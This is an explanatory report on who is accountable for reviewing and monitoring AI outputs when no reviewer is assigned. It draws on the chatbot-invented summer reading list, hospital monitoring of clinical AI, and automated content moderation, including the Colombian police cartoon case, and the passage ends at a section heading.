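# Who is accountable for reviewing AI outputs when no one is assigned the role?

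## What does it mean for an AI output to have no reviewer?

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI), including hospitals, social media platforms, software companies and publishers, often promise that a person checks its output before anyone relies on it. They can keep that promise only if somebody has the job of checking. In some deployments nobody has that job. In others a whole team has it but no member acts, or the person who has it is unable to do it. It then becomes necessary to ask separately who had the duty to check the output, who could have checked it, and who has to answer for it afterwards.

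### The summer reading list

The Philadelphia Inquirer on 15 May 2025 and the Chicago Sun-Times on 18 May carried "Heat Index", a thick supplement on summer activities. KPBS (2025) reported that only five of the 15 titles on its summer reading list were real. The list credited real authors with books they had never written, including *The Last Algorithm* by Andy Weir and *Nightshade Market* by Min Jin Lee. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found that the supplement also quoted a man described as a national park official, who had never worked for the park service, and a Cornell food anthropologist who does not seem to exist.

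Marco Buscaglia, a Chicago freelancer, wrote much of the supplement. According to IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up*, Buscaglia began in February for a March deadline and did not know which newspapers would run the result. He thought about consulting Goodreads or calling local bookshops for recommendations, then asked a chatbot. Buscaglia told Beres and Warzel that he normally checks sources but did not this time; he did his freelance work late at night, after a day job. Checking the titles in a library catalogue would have taken a few minutes. He never disputed that checking was his duty, and he was the only person in the chain who knew that a chatbot had supplied the titles.

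The draft went to King Features, a unit of the media company Hearst that sells comics, columns and ready-made inserts to newspapers. King Features apparently accepted it without substantive changes. Somebody there could have looked up the books, but Bauder (2025), in *Fictional fiction*, could not establish who at the company was responsible for editing Buscaglia's material. King Features said it had a strict policy against creating material with AI and that the freelancer had not disclosed using it. That may explain why nobody suspected a chatbot, but not why nobody caught ten nonexistent books, which would have been errors even if a person had made them up.

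The circulation department at the Sun-Times handled the purchase. In *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*, a spokesman for Chicago Public Media, the nonprofit that owns the paper, told 404 Media that no one at the organisation had reviewed the section, and that it had historically not reviewed inserts from King Features. He said that because the material came from a newspaper publisher, "we falsely made the assumption there would be an editorial process". The chief executive, Melissa Bell, later published an apology. In a passage that Mariotti quotes in *Why Did No One at the Chicago Sun-Times Read a Fake...*, she wrote that the circulation department had not submitted the pages to anyone on the editorial team. Bell had asked about the inserts when she took the job in September 2024, and had let them continue. "I didn't deeply investigate the editions", she admitted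 in a Telander column, *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism*, and gave revenue as the reason.

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025) that its newsroom also had no part in editing or producing the supplement, although the paper's name was on the cover. This is ordinary practice. Bayne, a former editor at the weekly Chicago Reader, explains in *journalism dreams* that newspapers buy such inserts as a business decision, that the pages never pass through the newsroom, and that contracts often require papers to run them unchanged. Such a clause would have stopped an editor from correcting the list, though presumably not from warning the publisher against printing it.

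The newspapers relied on King Features, King Features relied on its freelancer to follow the rules, and the freelancer relied on a chatbot. Readers found the problem. Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way* dates the first public warning to the evening of Monday 19 May, when a book blogger posted a photograph of the list, four days after the Inquirer had printed it. It is also unclear how many papers ran the insert. Bauder reports that King Features said only these two did, while The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the company said "a handful".

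Such failures continued after the episode. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of them in *AI journalism mistakes*, which by July 2026 included a New York Times quotation that was an AI summary of a politician's views. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under an invented author's name and became suspicious only when an invoice arrived under a different name.

### Review, responsibility and accountability

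An AI output is reviewed when a person who can change or stop it examines it, before or soon after it takes effect. By this definition, neither the circulation staff in Chicago nor the blogger reviewed "Heat Index", because the staff could have stopped it but did not examine its claims, and the blogger examined it closely but had no power over it.

Monitoring means tracking how a system performs over many outputs without judging each one. King Features, for instance, might have counted the corrections each freelancer's work needed. After several bad supplements, the count would have pointed to a problem, but it would not have kept *Nightshade Market* out of the paper.

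An organisation has a human in the loop when, by its own account, a person reviews or approves AI outputs before they take effect. Nobody used the phrase about "Heat Index", and most of those involved did not know that AI had been used, but the production process resembled such an arrangement. Beres and Warzel point out that the material should have had to get past a writer, editors at King Features and staff at two newspapers. Bell said in the apology, which Belshaw quotes in *It's so emblematic of the moment we're in*, that people, not AI, submitted the stories, sent them to partners and put them in print. Bell meant this as an admission of human error, but it also describes a process in which people handled the stories at every stage and nobody reviewed them, which is why "a human was involved" is a weak assurance.

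Responsibility means having a duty, in advance, to see that something is done. Buscaglia had that duty for his own copy, but it is hard to find anyone else who did. King Features and the Inquirer both had policies against AI-produced content, and Chicago Public Media was still drafting an AI policy. But a ban on AI places an obligation on writers without assigning an editor to read the pages, and a company that depends on writers to disclose their own violations will miss the ones they hide.

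Accountability comes afterwards. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever is entitled to an explanation. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify their conduct; the forum can ask questions and pass judgement; the actor may face consequences. Each part of the definition can be present or absent, and "Heat Index" shows the range:

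- Buscaglia explained himself to every reporter who called, called himself "fully accountable", and lost his work with King Features.
- King Features issued a statement. Its chief executive then declined to comment to Ragan, and a spokeswoman declined to answer written questions about the AI policy. The public got an account that it could not question.
- Chicago Public Media published Bell's apology of some 2,400 words. Its statement of 20 May, which Miller (2025) reproduces in *Sun-Times in AI flap*, told subscribers that they would not pay for the edition. The newsroom's union, acting as a second forum, called on management to prevent a repeat.

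Liability is a narrower concept, meaning a legal obligation to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Losing a client is not liability, and neither is a refund that a newspaper offers voluntarily. A reader who went to a bookshop for the invented *Nightshade Market* lost an afternoon, which is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. If the chatbot had invented advice on which wild mushrooms to eat, the question of liability would have come up at once, even though everyone involved had done the same things.

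Distinguishing these terms helps reconcile two views among commentators. Kennedy (2025), in *That AI-generated list of fake books was published by a Hearst subsidiary*, did not really blame editors at either newspaper, since the supplement came from a respected media company, and held that King Features should have edited it thoroughly. Beres and Warzel were less forgiving, and noted that both papers had put their own logos on the front. These views are more compatible than they seem, because an editor whom nobody asked to read the insert had no duty to read it, but the company that sold it under its own name still owed its readers an explanation. The Sun-Times conceded as much when it wrote that audiences expect "content with our name on it" to meet its standards.

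### Four ways a reviewer goes missing

Sometimes the organisation never created the role. At the Sun-Times, reviewing King Features inserts was nobody's job and, by the owner's account, never had been. In a hypothetical case, a letting agency's chatbot tells a tenant that the notice period is two weeks when it is two months. The agency's manager assumed that the software company checked the chatbot's answers, while the software company assumed that the agency did. Their contract covers uptime and data protection but doesn't mention checking the answers. A missing role like this is hard to notice from inside the organisation because no task is visibly left undone.

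In other organisations a group holds the role. A museum might translate its exhibition labels with AI and send the drafts to a mailbox that six curators share. Any of them may object, but each sees five other names on the list, so nobody does, and a label goes up that dates a bronze to the wrong century. One cause is what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less obliged to act when others could. The Sun-Times's remedy is close to this arrangement. A spokesman told Ragan that a new Standards team and newsroom editors would review all licensed content from then on. That is much better than having no reviewer, but unless the team assigns each supplement to one person, the duty still belongs to a group.

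Assigning a named reviewer, an identified person with the duty to review, is not enough if that person lacks the time, information or authority to do the job. Suppose an insurer's AI system writes letters refusing claims, and one clerk has to approve 400 of them in a seven-hour day, or about one a minute. The clerk sees each letter but not the claim file, and can send a letter back for rewording but cannot reverse a refusal. The clerk is recorded as approving all 400, but this is approval without review, meaning a recorded sign-off by someone who has not examined the output enough to judge it. The clerk lacks time, information and authority, but lacking any one of them is enough to make the assignment inadequate. An editor who reads a supplement carefully under a contract that forbids changes has the time and information, but cannot correct any errors.

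In the remaining case, review once happened but lapsed because the staff, the volume of work or the software changed. For example, a planning officer in a small town might read every AI summary of residents' objections before councillors see it. The officer retires, and the successor's job description omits the task. A few months later, a software update starts sending the summaries straight to the councillors. The council's written procedure still requires an officer to read each one, so anyone who consults it will conclude that review is taking place.

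Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) pointed out that the scandal followed a 20% cut to the paper's editorial staff. But the Sun-Times was already printing King Features inserts unread before the cut, so review of the inserts cannot have lapsed because those journalists left. Telander, who took a buyout in the same round, makes a better argument for a lapse when he says that Sun-Times employees would once have produced a summer section themselves. On that view, review was lost when the paper decided to buy such pages instead of writing them, since bought pages bypassed the newsroom. Whether this counts as a lapse depends on how far back one starts, but the remedy is the same either way.

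### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Philosophers have two older concepts for cases where harm occurs and nobody seems accountable for it. People often confuse them, but they concern different problems.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government, named the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a policy, in such different ways, that it is hard to identify anyone as morally responsible for the outcome. Better records would not always help, because even if we knew exactly what each official did, we might find no single contribution large enough, or made with enough knowledge, to justify blaming that official for the whole outcome. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where teams and companies build systems partly from components made by others. One of Nissenbaum's examples was the Therac-25, a radiation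 therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, after failings by many people in more than one organisation. Nissenbaum did not accept the difficulty as an excuse, and warned against letting it become normal for no one to answer for such harm.

The problem of many hands applies most directly to the shared role, where six curators share one mailbox. It also applies to the role that nobody created, when separate organisations each assume that checking is another's responsibility. "Heat Index" is a mild case, because one contributor was plainly at fault and volunteered to take the blame. His fault explains why the list existed, but not fully why it reached homes in two cities, which also depended on King Features and the newspapers.

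*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn create a gap in responsibility. Traditionally, the manufacturer or operator of a machine answers for what it does, but it is fair to blame people only for what they could foresee and control. Matthias argues that the makers and operators of learning machines are in principle unable to predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be held morally responsible or liable for it. Society can then give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents the argument as a matter of degree: the less people can control or intervene in a technology's behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Whether such gaps exist is disputed.

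Of the four ways, Matthias's gap belongs with the named reviewer who lacks information or authority. It can also describe a lapse that follows a software change, when a system keeps learning after its reviewer has learned how it behaves. It fits the reading list poorly. Nobody could have predicted that a chatbot would invent *Nightshade Market*, but it was common knowledge by 2025 that chatbots invent things, and a person can check a finished list without predicting what will be on it. Even the insurance clerk is only a partial example. The clerk cannot judge the refusals because the employer withholds the claim files and allows a minute per letter, and the employer could change both tomorrow. The gap would exist only if the clerk had the file, the time and the power to overturn a refusal, and still could not tell whether the system was right.

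## Who checks clinical AI once a hospital is using it?

A clinician who reads an AI-drafted reply to a patient is better placed to check the AI's work than the insurance clerk with 400 letters, because the clinician can open the patient's record and rewrite or delete the draft. But nobody can learn much from a single draft about whether the tool is getting worse. Monitoring that is a separate job, and in many hospitals it is hard to say who is responsible for it.

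US hospitals now have a lot of AI to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates that 81% of the country's non-federal acute care hospitals used AI in 2025, based on 2,203 hospitals' answers to that year's technology survey by the American Hospital Association, a trade body. By its estimates, 77% used generative AI, which produces new text, and 69% used predictive AI, which predicts how likely something is, such as a patient developing sepsis. The paper describes generative AI use as more than double the 2024 rate, but the 2024 figure of about 32% counted only tools built into a hospital's electronic health record. Counted the same way, the 2025 figure is 61%, which is close to double.

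The most common use was software that records a consultation and drafts the clinician's note, at 73% of hospitals, followed by predicting inpatients' risks, at 70%. AI drafted messages to patients at 42% of hospitals, wrote discharge summaries at 34% and summarised charts for nurses changing shift at 33%. Hospitals with any AI reported about nine uses on average.

### Reviewing an output and monitoring a tool

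Hospitals generally treat the clinician who uses an output as its reviewer. The doctor signs the note, the nurse decides whether to act on the risk score, and whoever answers the patient's message presses send. Chatbots that answer patients directly, which 32% of hospitals had in 2025, are an exception because the patient is the first person to read the answer unless the hospital arranges otherwise.

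Suppose a drafting tool gets a drug dose wrong in one message out of 200, in a clinic where 40 clinicians each receive five drafts a day. The clinic gets an average of one bad draft a day, but each clinician sees one only roughly every two months. Even if they correct every error, each of them could reasonably think it was a one-off. A person who counted corrections across the clinic would notice the problem within a week or two.

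In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) report a similar worry from a clinical informaticist, a specialist in the data and software that clinicians use. The informaticist imagined a tool that worked badly for middle-aged Muslim women, where one nurse noticed the problem with one patient, another nurse had noticed something like it the year before, and nobody connected the cases.

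The count does nothing, though, for the patient who received the wrong dose today, so a hospital needs somebody to do each job.

Clinical tools need monitoring because they can get worse even when no one changes them. A predictive model learns from past data, and its predictions become less reliable as the hospital's current data diverge from that past data. This is called data drift. The cause may be a new scanner, different laboratory equipment, a revised treatment guideline or a change in how common a disease is. One informaticist whom Owens and colleagues interviewed routinely calculates drift and said that the predictions always drift, sometimes within a single week, because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays.

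### Who has the duty to monitor

The companies that sell clinical AI tools are partly responsible for checking them. US and EU regulators require manufacturers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*). But much of the AI in a hospital falls outside that requirement because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has limited jurisdiction over software that is not a medical device.

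Other US agencies each oversee part of clinical AI, as Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) describe in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. The FDA examines devices mainly before they reach the market. The federal health IT office requires disclosures about predictive tools, and the agency that runs Medicare influences hospitals through payment and its conditions for taking part in the program. Privacy law covers data, and consumer protection law covers misleading claims. No single body has authority over a tool from its approval through its years of use. Conteh and colleagues list monitoring after deployment and unclear accountability among the four main gaps in this system.

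*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of 19 governance frameworks, found that 16 called for maintenance and monitoring. Among the national frameworks, some called for regular audits and reports, and others for a national monitoring system. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification in the responsible use of AI, with governance as one of its five areas, according to HIT Consultant (2026). The certification is voluntary.

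In practice, the duty to monitor tends to fall to the hospital. *From scanner to scalpel*, which concerns AI in radiology and neurosurgery, likewise observes that in many health systems individual organisations make the key decisions about validation, safety and oversight. It recommends that they assign responsibilities for each stage of a tool's life instead of relying on the clinician at the end.

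### What hospitals say they evaluate

In its questionnaire, AHA (2025) asked hospitals what share of their AI tools they had evaluated on their own patients' data, with separate questions for predictive and generative AI. Richwine and colleagues report on adoption but not on the answers to these questions. The evaluation rates below come from the 2023 and 2024 surveys and are for predictive AI only, so they do not cover the note-taking and message-drafting tools that spread quickly afterwards.

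*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses data from the 2024 survey. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses data from both the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Their figures for 2024 differ, probably because the two teams selected their hospitals differently. The percentages are the share of hospitals using predictive AI that said they had carried out each check on most or all of their models.

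| Check on most or all models | 2023 (Huang and colleagues) | 2024 (Huang and colleagues) | 2024 (Everson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.6% | 70.7% | 65.6% |
| Bias | 45% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Performance after deployment | no figure | 58.1% | 53.3% |

The rates improved over the year, but Everson and colleagues found that only 46.7% of these hospitals did all three checks for most or all of their models, while 32.6% did none of the three at that level. Including hospitals that checked only some or a few of their models, 82% checked accuracy in 2024, 74% checked bias and 79% did some monitoring after deployment. But checking a model that predicts missed appointments does not help a patient whose treatment depends on an unchecked sepsis score.

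In 2024, 15% of hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias, and 18% did not know whether anyone monitored them after deployment. The AHA had asked that the person who knew most about the hospital's technology complete the survey. Huang and colleagues also report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. Such a large rise in one year may partly reflect a change in how people answered, but a hospital that does not know who developed a model will struggle to report a fault in it.

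Hospitals that evaluated their predictive models most thoroughly were slower to adopt generative AI than some that evaluated less. In 2024, 61% of hospitals that did only one of the three checks for most of their predictive models already had generative AI in their record system. Of those that did all three, 40% had it and another 40% planned to have it within a year. Only 28% of hospitals that did none had it, perhaps because they had less technology of any kind. Everson and colleagues see a risk that some hospitals are adopting generative tools without complete safeguards. The more careful evaluators may simply have been waiting to see how the tools performed elsewhere.

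All these figures come from hospitals' self-reports, and only about half of the hospitals responded, although the researchers weighted the answers to correct for that. The 2025 form also let a hospital count any "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring of accuracy, bias or impact", with no minimum frequency. A hospital that tested a model once, three months after switching it on, could give the same answer as one that tests every week.

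### Whom hospitals name as accountable

The AHA also asked who was accountable for evaluating AI, and let hospitals tick as many answers as applied. In 2024, among hospitals using predictive AI:

- 66% named a committee or task force for AI
- 60% named the heads of divisions or departments
- 56% named a committee for clinical decision support
- 55% named a designated senior executive
- 41% named IT staff
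- 3% chose "none of the above"

Some 74% named more than one of these, and about a quarter named four.

Naming several bodies may be sensible. Banks commonly divide the checking of their financial models between the staff who use them, a separate risk team and internal auditors, and give each a different task. A hospital could do the same, with department heads reporting problems, IT staff testing for drift and a committee deciding whether to switch a tool off. But another hospital could tick the same boxes even if each of these groups assumed the other two were doing the checking.

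The AHA's form also leaves out half of what Bovens means by accountability. It records the possible actors but no forum to question them, so the answers don't distinguish a committee that reports to the hospital's board every quarter from one that reports to nobody.

The AHA's 2025 survey form has no question about who reads individual AI outputs.

### The responsibility vacuum

Interviews give a better idea of what monitoring involves in practice. Owens and colleagues use the term "responsibility vacuum" for cases where several professions help put AI into use, but nobody claims the work of maintaining and monitoring it. They interviewed 21 people for 30 to 60 minutes each: ten clinical informaticists, five specialists in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians.

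Most of the institutions and research groups monitored their tools ad hoc. A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic medical centre recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The centre then decided to check once a year because that was better than nothing. A physician and scientist at another large academic system described putting a tool into use and, at some later point, comparing its performance with the published results. Some interviewees described dashboards that track drift and compare a model's performance across racial groups or between men and women, with thresholds that prompt staff to retrain it, but they also called these fuller procedures "pie in the sky". Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic institutions building their own AI.

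In an interview, a computer scientist who had once worked in a medical institution's IT department described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months. Nobody noticed until a researcher looked at the data and said they made no sense. This is one person's recollection, and the interviewee did not say the system used AI, so it doesn't show how often clinical AI fails, but it does illustrate how a fault can go undetected. Doctors presumably saw many of those results one patient at a time, while the researcher was looking at them together.

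When Owens and colleagues asked who should monitor clinical AI, people tended to name someone else. A computer scientist who develops models thought that checking their performance in a hospital was not a researcher's role, and that the hospital's IT team was too overwhelmed with old software to do it. Another computer scientist agreed that IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". A legal or policy expert worried that hospitals were leaving too much to the physician, and compared this to taking every player except the goalkeeper off a football pitch. The first computer scientist concluded that no existing job was a natural fit and that hospitals might have to create a new, well-paid one.

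Several people favoured involving more kinds of staff in decisions about AI. One computer scientist's reason was partly defensive: if the team got something wrong, "then you can all share the blame together". A team may well make better decisions than one executive, but sharing the blame makes it harder to hold anyone in particular accountable.

One informaticist was promoting a different model, based on hospital laboratories. Under federal rules, a US clinical laboratory must appoint a director as the single point of contact. The laboratory must validate each test locally, even if the FDA has approved it. The director can delegate work but must document the oversight. An equivalent role for AI would at least tell inspectors whom to contact.

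Owens and colleagues argue that lack of knowledge can't explain why the vacuum persists, because nearly all their interviewees knew about drift and biased data. One informaticist said that people will admit to the problems if pressed, then add that they don't want to be "left behind". Hospitals and developers gain more from launching new tools than from maintaining old ones. The paper also draws on the sociologist Linsey McGoey's idea of strategic ignorance, in which not knowing something can be an active practice that serves an institution's interests. A hospital that doesn't monitor its AI may avoid liability for harm to patients that monitoring could have revealed, because it can say it never knew.

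The interviews support the part about speed better than the part about liability. In the quoted passages, people talk about the pressure to keep up, but nobody describes a hospital deciding against monitoring for fear of what it would find. The interviews also suggest more ordinary explanations. Monitoring costs money, there is little agreement on what to measure, and few interviewees could name a monitoring product that satisfied them. One informaticist kept training junior engineers who then left for better-paid jobs, taking their knowledge of the models with them. The explanation matters because more money would help a hospital that can't afford monitoring but would do little for one that prefers not to look.

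This is also a small study. The researchers recruited interviewees through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from earlier interviewees, and everyone they interviewed did some academic research. People who study AI's failures may be especially ready to talk about them. But academic medical centres tend to have more specialists than small rural hospitals, where monitoring could easily be worse. The researchers stopped when interviews no longer produced new themes, which is a reasonable way to collect the range of views but not to measure how common each one is.

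In the national survey, more than half of hospitals using predictive AI said they monitored most or all of their models. This seems to contradict the interviews, but both could be true if much of that monitoring resembles the annual check at the academic centre, which would count in the survey but is much less than a structured plan.

### Radiologists and their vendors

Chow and colleagues note that radiology accounted for 777 of the 1,016 AI-enabled devices the FDA had cleared by December 2024. That should put it ahead of other specialties. Between April and June 2024 they interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the US, all with experience of AI or an interest in it. Most of the radiologists' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use.

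Departments usually monitored AI by manually comparing its results on past cases with the radiologists' written reports, which they treated as correct. This is simple and needs no special software, but it can miss errors if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report. If the AI misled the radiologist, the report will agree with it, and the comparison will count their shared mistake as a success. Some departments also asked users to flag disagreements, but busy radiologists did so inconsistently because it added to their work. A couple of years earlier, many departments were not making even the manual comparison. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis.

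Some radiologists emphasised their own duty of care, which obliges them to make sure a tool does not harm their patient. Others thought they shared responsibility with the vendor, which has a legal duty to monitor how its device performs. Distinguishing between reviewing individual scans and monitoring the device resolves part of this disagreement. A duty of care to one patient is a reason to examine that patient's scan properly, whatever the software's output. Monitoring a device across thousands of scans is closer to what regulators already require of the vendor.

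The vendor has the legal duty to monitor its product but can't do it alone, because the hospital holds the scans and the reports. Approval to share data was often slow, and some vendors had no meaningful way to monitor their products or no clear instructions to offer. Hospitals lack the time to collect performance data and may feel that they are doing the vendor's work for nothing. Some radiologists wanted vendors to compensate hospitals for the effort.

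For *The ‘Wild West’ of Medicine*, Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners in the US and UK who had helped to govern AI in radiology. They found responsibility similarly unsettled. Committees differed between hospitals in membership, remit and role, and clinicians often volunteered for governance work. Volunteers may do this work very well, but when one moves to another hospital, there may be no vacancy to fill.

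Neither study can establish what most radiology departments do. Chow's group approached 36 people, and 20 declined or did not reply. The interviewer knew nine of the 16 participants professionally and was working for a radiology AI company at the time. These ties may have made participants more candid about technical problems or more polite about vendors. Still, both studies come from a specialty with more experience of AI than most, and they agree with Owens and colleagues on the main point, that people broadly accept that somebody should monitor these tools but have not settled who.

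### The unattended inbox

A message or test result normally goes to a particular clinician, which seems to make reviewing a single output the easier job to assign, but having a named recipient does not ensure a timely diagnosis. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which cares for 9 million veterans, learned this before generative AI arrived. *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (Powell, Sittig and colleagues, 2020) examined 214 of the VA's root cause analyses, which staff carry out after a patient is harmed or nearly harmed. The analyses covered outpatient delays between January 2013 and July 2018. In 88 of them, information technology had contributed to a late diagnosis, and in 55 of those the patient had cancer. The median delay was six months among the cases where it could be calculated.

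The technology had usually worked. In 34 of the 88 cases, the system sent a notification and nobody acted on it. In 18, the clinic had not arranged adequate cover for an absent staff member. One clinician was on maternity leave when biopsy results arrived, and no one else received them. Imaging results went to a trainee doctor who had finished the rotation and left. Each result had a named recipient, so anyone checking the system would have found nothing missing.

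Review could fail even when someone had arranged for a colleague to cover. One clinician standing in for a colleague received more than 200 notifications in a day and missed an abnormal result. Another clinician, asked in a note to correct an order, signed the note without making the correction, so the record looked in order even though the note had been approved without review.

In 11 cases it was unclear who should follow up. In one, a dermatologist consulted electronically recommended a clinic visit, but neither the dermatologist nor the primary care doctor ordered it, because local practice varied. In another, a primary care doctor and a specialist both received the biopsy results, but neither took appropriate action.

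These are investigations of things that went wrong, so they can't show how often an inbox goes unread or how many results clinicians handled correctly. After the team agreed on a method, one researcher categorised most of the cases alone. Test results also differ from AI drafts, because a doctor has to decide how to act on a biopsy result but has to check a draft reply for errors, even though it may already look finished.

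When a hospital relies on the patient's own doctor to review AI drafts, someone else has to read them if that doctor is on holiday, falls ill or changes jobs. Unless the hospital decides who that is, the drafts will either wait or go to a colleague with a full inbox.

In five of the VA cases, staff had used the record system to list patients with high-risk results, such as a positive hepatitis C test, so that the clinical team could follow them up. The lists identified the right patients, but the diagnoses still came late because someone still had to work through the names.

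## Who reviews the decisions of automated content moderation?

When a social media platform's software removes a post, the platform has to notify only the user who posted it, whereas the VA's record system sent each test result to a clinician. Platforms restrict millions of items a day automatically, and in many cases an employee looks at an item only if somebody complains.

### The path of one post

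Suppose a collector in Lyon photographs an antique sword and offers it for sale on a large platform that bans the sale of weapons. Companies differ in the details, but the post could go through these steps:

1. Software turns the photograph into a string of data, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes in a matching bank, a store of images that the platform has already judged. If it finds a match, it can delete the post, add a warning or leave it alone. No person need look at this post, though people may have looked at the earlier image.
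2. If there is no match, a classifier, meaning an AI model that sorts content into categories, estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. In a typical design, software removes the posts with high scores, leaves up those with low scores and sends the uncertain ones to a moderator. No person need look at the rest.
3. The platform tells the collector what it did and why, as EU law requires it to do whenever it restricts content, according to the European Commission. Software can write and send the notice.
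4. The collector decides whether to appeal. If the collector gives up, the case ends, possibly without any employee having seen the sword.
5. On appeal, a person may look at the post for the first time. How much that person has to do depends on the law and the platform.
6. A collector who loses the appeal can go to an outside body. In the EU there are organisations that settle such disputes, and users of Facebook and Instagram can also try the Oversight Board, a panel that their owner, Meta, set up and whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. People do examine these cases, but only a tiny share of posts gets this far.

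If the classifier wrongly leaves a post up, another user may report it, but software can handle that report too. If nobody reports the post, no further review has to take place.

Banks and classifiers make different kinds of mistake. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a US advocacy group, distinguishes banks, which find duplicates of content a company has already identified, from tools, such as classifiers, that detect new examples. A classifier can misjudge a sword because its training data included none like it. A bank repeats a judgement somebody made earlier, so one mistake can affect everyone who posts the same image.

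### The Colombian police cartoon

In September 2020, during protests that followed a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. The comment had received three views and no reports when Meta's software removed it 16 months later, in January 2022.

In the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the cartoon matched an image in a bank for criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had added the image by mistake, and that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank. The decision does not establish whether two people made the same mistake or the safeguard failed.

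The software removed the same cartoon when other people posted it. Of those users, 215 appealed, and reviewers sided with 210 of them. But Meta rejected the appeal from the user whose case reached the Board, and kept the comment down under a different rule, on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that the cartoon broke neither rule. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* says that the company first took the comment down "upon initial review", but the Board describes that first step as an automatic match. Someone who read only Meta's page could reasonably think that a person had looked at the comment from the start.

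People reviewed the individual appeals, and in 210 cases they judged the cartoon correctly and had that copy restored. But none of those decisions took the image out of the bank, so the software could keep removing other copies.

Meta had a system that raised an alert when users won an unusually high number of appeals against a banked image. It sent such an alert to an engineering team around the time of the Colombian removal, but the image was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta's attention. The Board could not tell whether the engineers had alerted the people who would judge whether the cartoon broke a rule. Unlike the imaginary clinic with one bad draft a day, where nobody noticed the pattern because nobody counted the corrections, Meta did count successful appeals, but apparently nobody had the job of acting on the alert by a particular date.

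The appeal reviewers had a duty to check individual posts, and the engineers could see that something was wrong with the bank, but no one was effectively responsible for the shared source of the errors.

The problem reached the Board through one of the few appeals that failed. Users who win their appeals have little reason to take the case to the Board. If Meta's reviewers had got all 215 appeals right, the image might have stayed in the bank longer.

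Once the Board took the case, Meta restored all the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on users' accounts. It fully answered 24 of the Board's 26 questions and partly answered the other two, one of which was about how it measured the banks' accuracy and error rates. Meta also barred the Board from publishing how many copies the software had removed, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of its systems. The Board could say only that the number was significant, "even considering Meta's scale of operation".

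The Board recommended that Meta re-examine banked images when users often win appeals against them, limit the time between flagging a banked image and removing it, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. The time limit would probably do the most to establish who is responsible, because Meta can't reliably meet a deadline without assigning someone to meet it.

### How much software decides alone

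The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to send a statement of reasons to a public database for each restriction they impose. In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Of these decisions, 43% were fully automated, or about nine million a day.

The figure needs careful reading because "automated" can refer to how content was detected or how the decision was made. Under the European Commission's *API and Schema*, platforms report separately whether they detected the content by automated means and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. If software finds a post and a moderator decides alone to remove it, only the detection is automated. The form has no field for the kind of software, so a simple word filter counts the same as a large language model.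 "Partially automated" could describe a moderator who studied the post for five minutes or one who accepted the software's suggestion in two seconds.

The 43% figure is also a poor measure of social media moderation. Maynard, who analysed the database for a personal blog, found that Google Shopping accounts for the large majority of statements, almost all of them about product listings. Judging whether a listing meets a marketplace's rules differs from judging whether a cartoon praises a criminal organisation.

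*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audits 630 million statements from eight platforms in the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none of theirs that way, and X labelled nearly all of its decisions as not automated.

These differences between platforms can't all be real. X acted on posts almost instantly, so it seems unlikely that a person read them first. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in separate transparency reports for the same six months. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions in the database as partially automated, but its own report gave very high levels of solely automated moderation. TikTok's figure is roughly consistent across the two sources, and may be high partly because TikTok labels automated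 decisions more faithfully than its competitors do.

The database also omits decisions to leave content up, because platforms send a statement only when they restrict something. If a classifier wrongly leaves up a threat, the database has no entry for it.

### Replacing moderators

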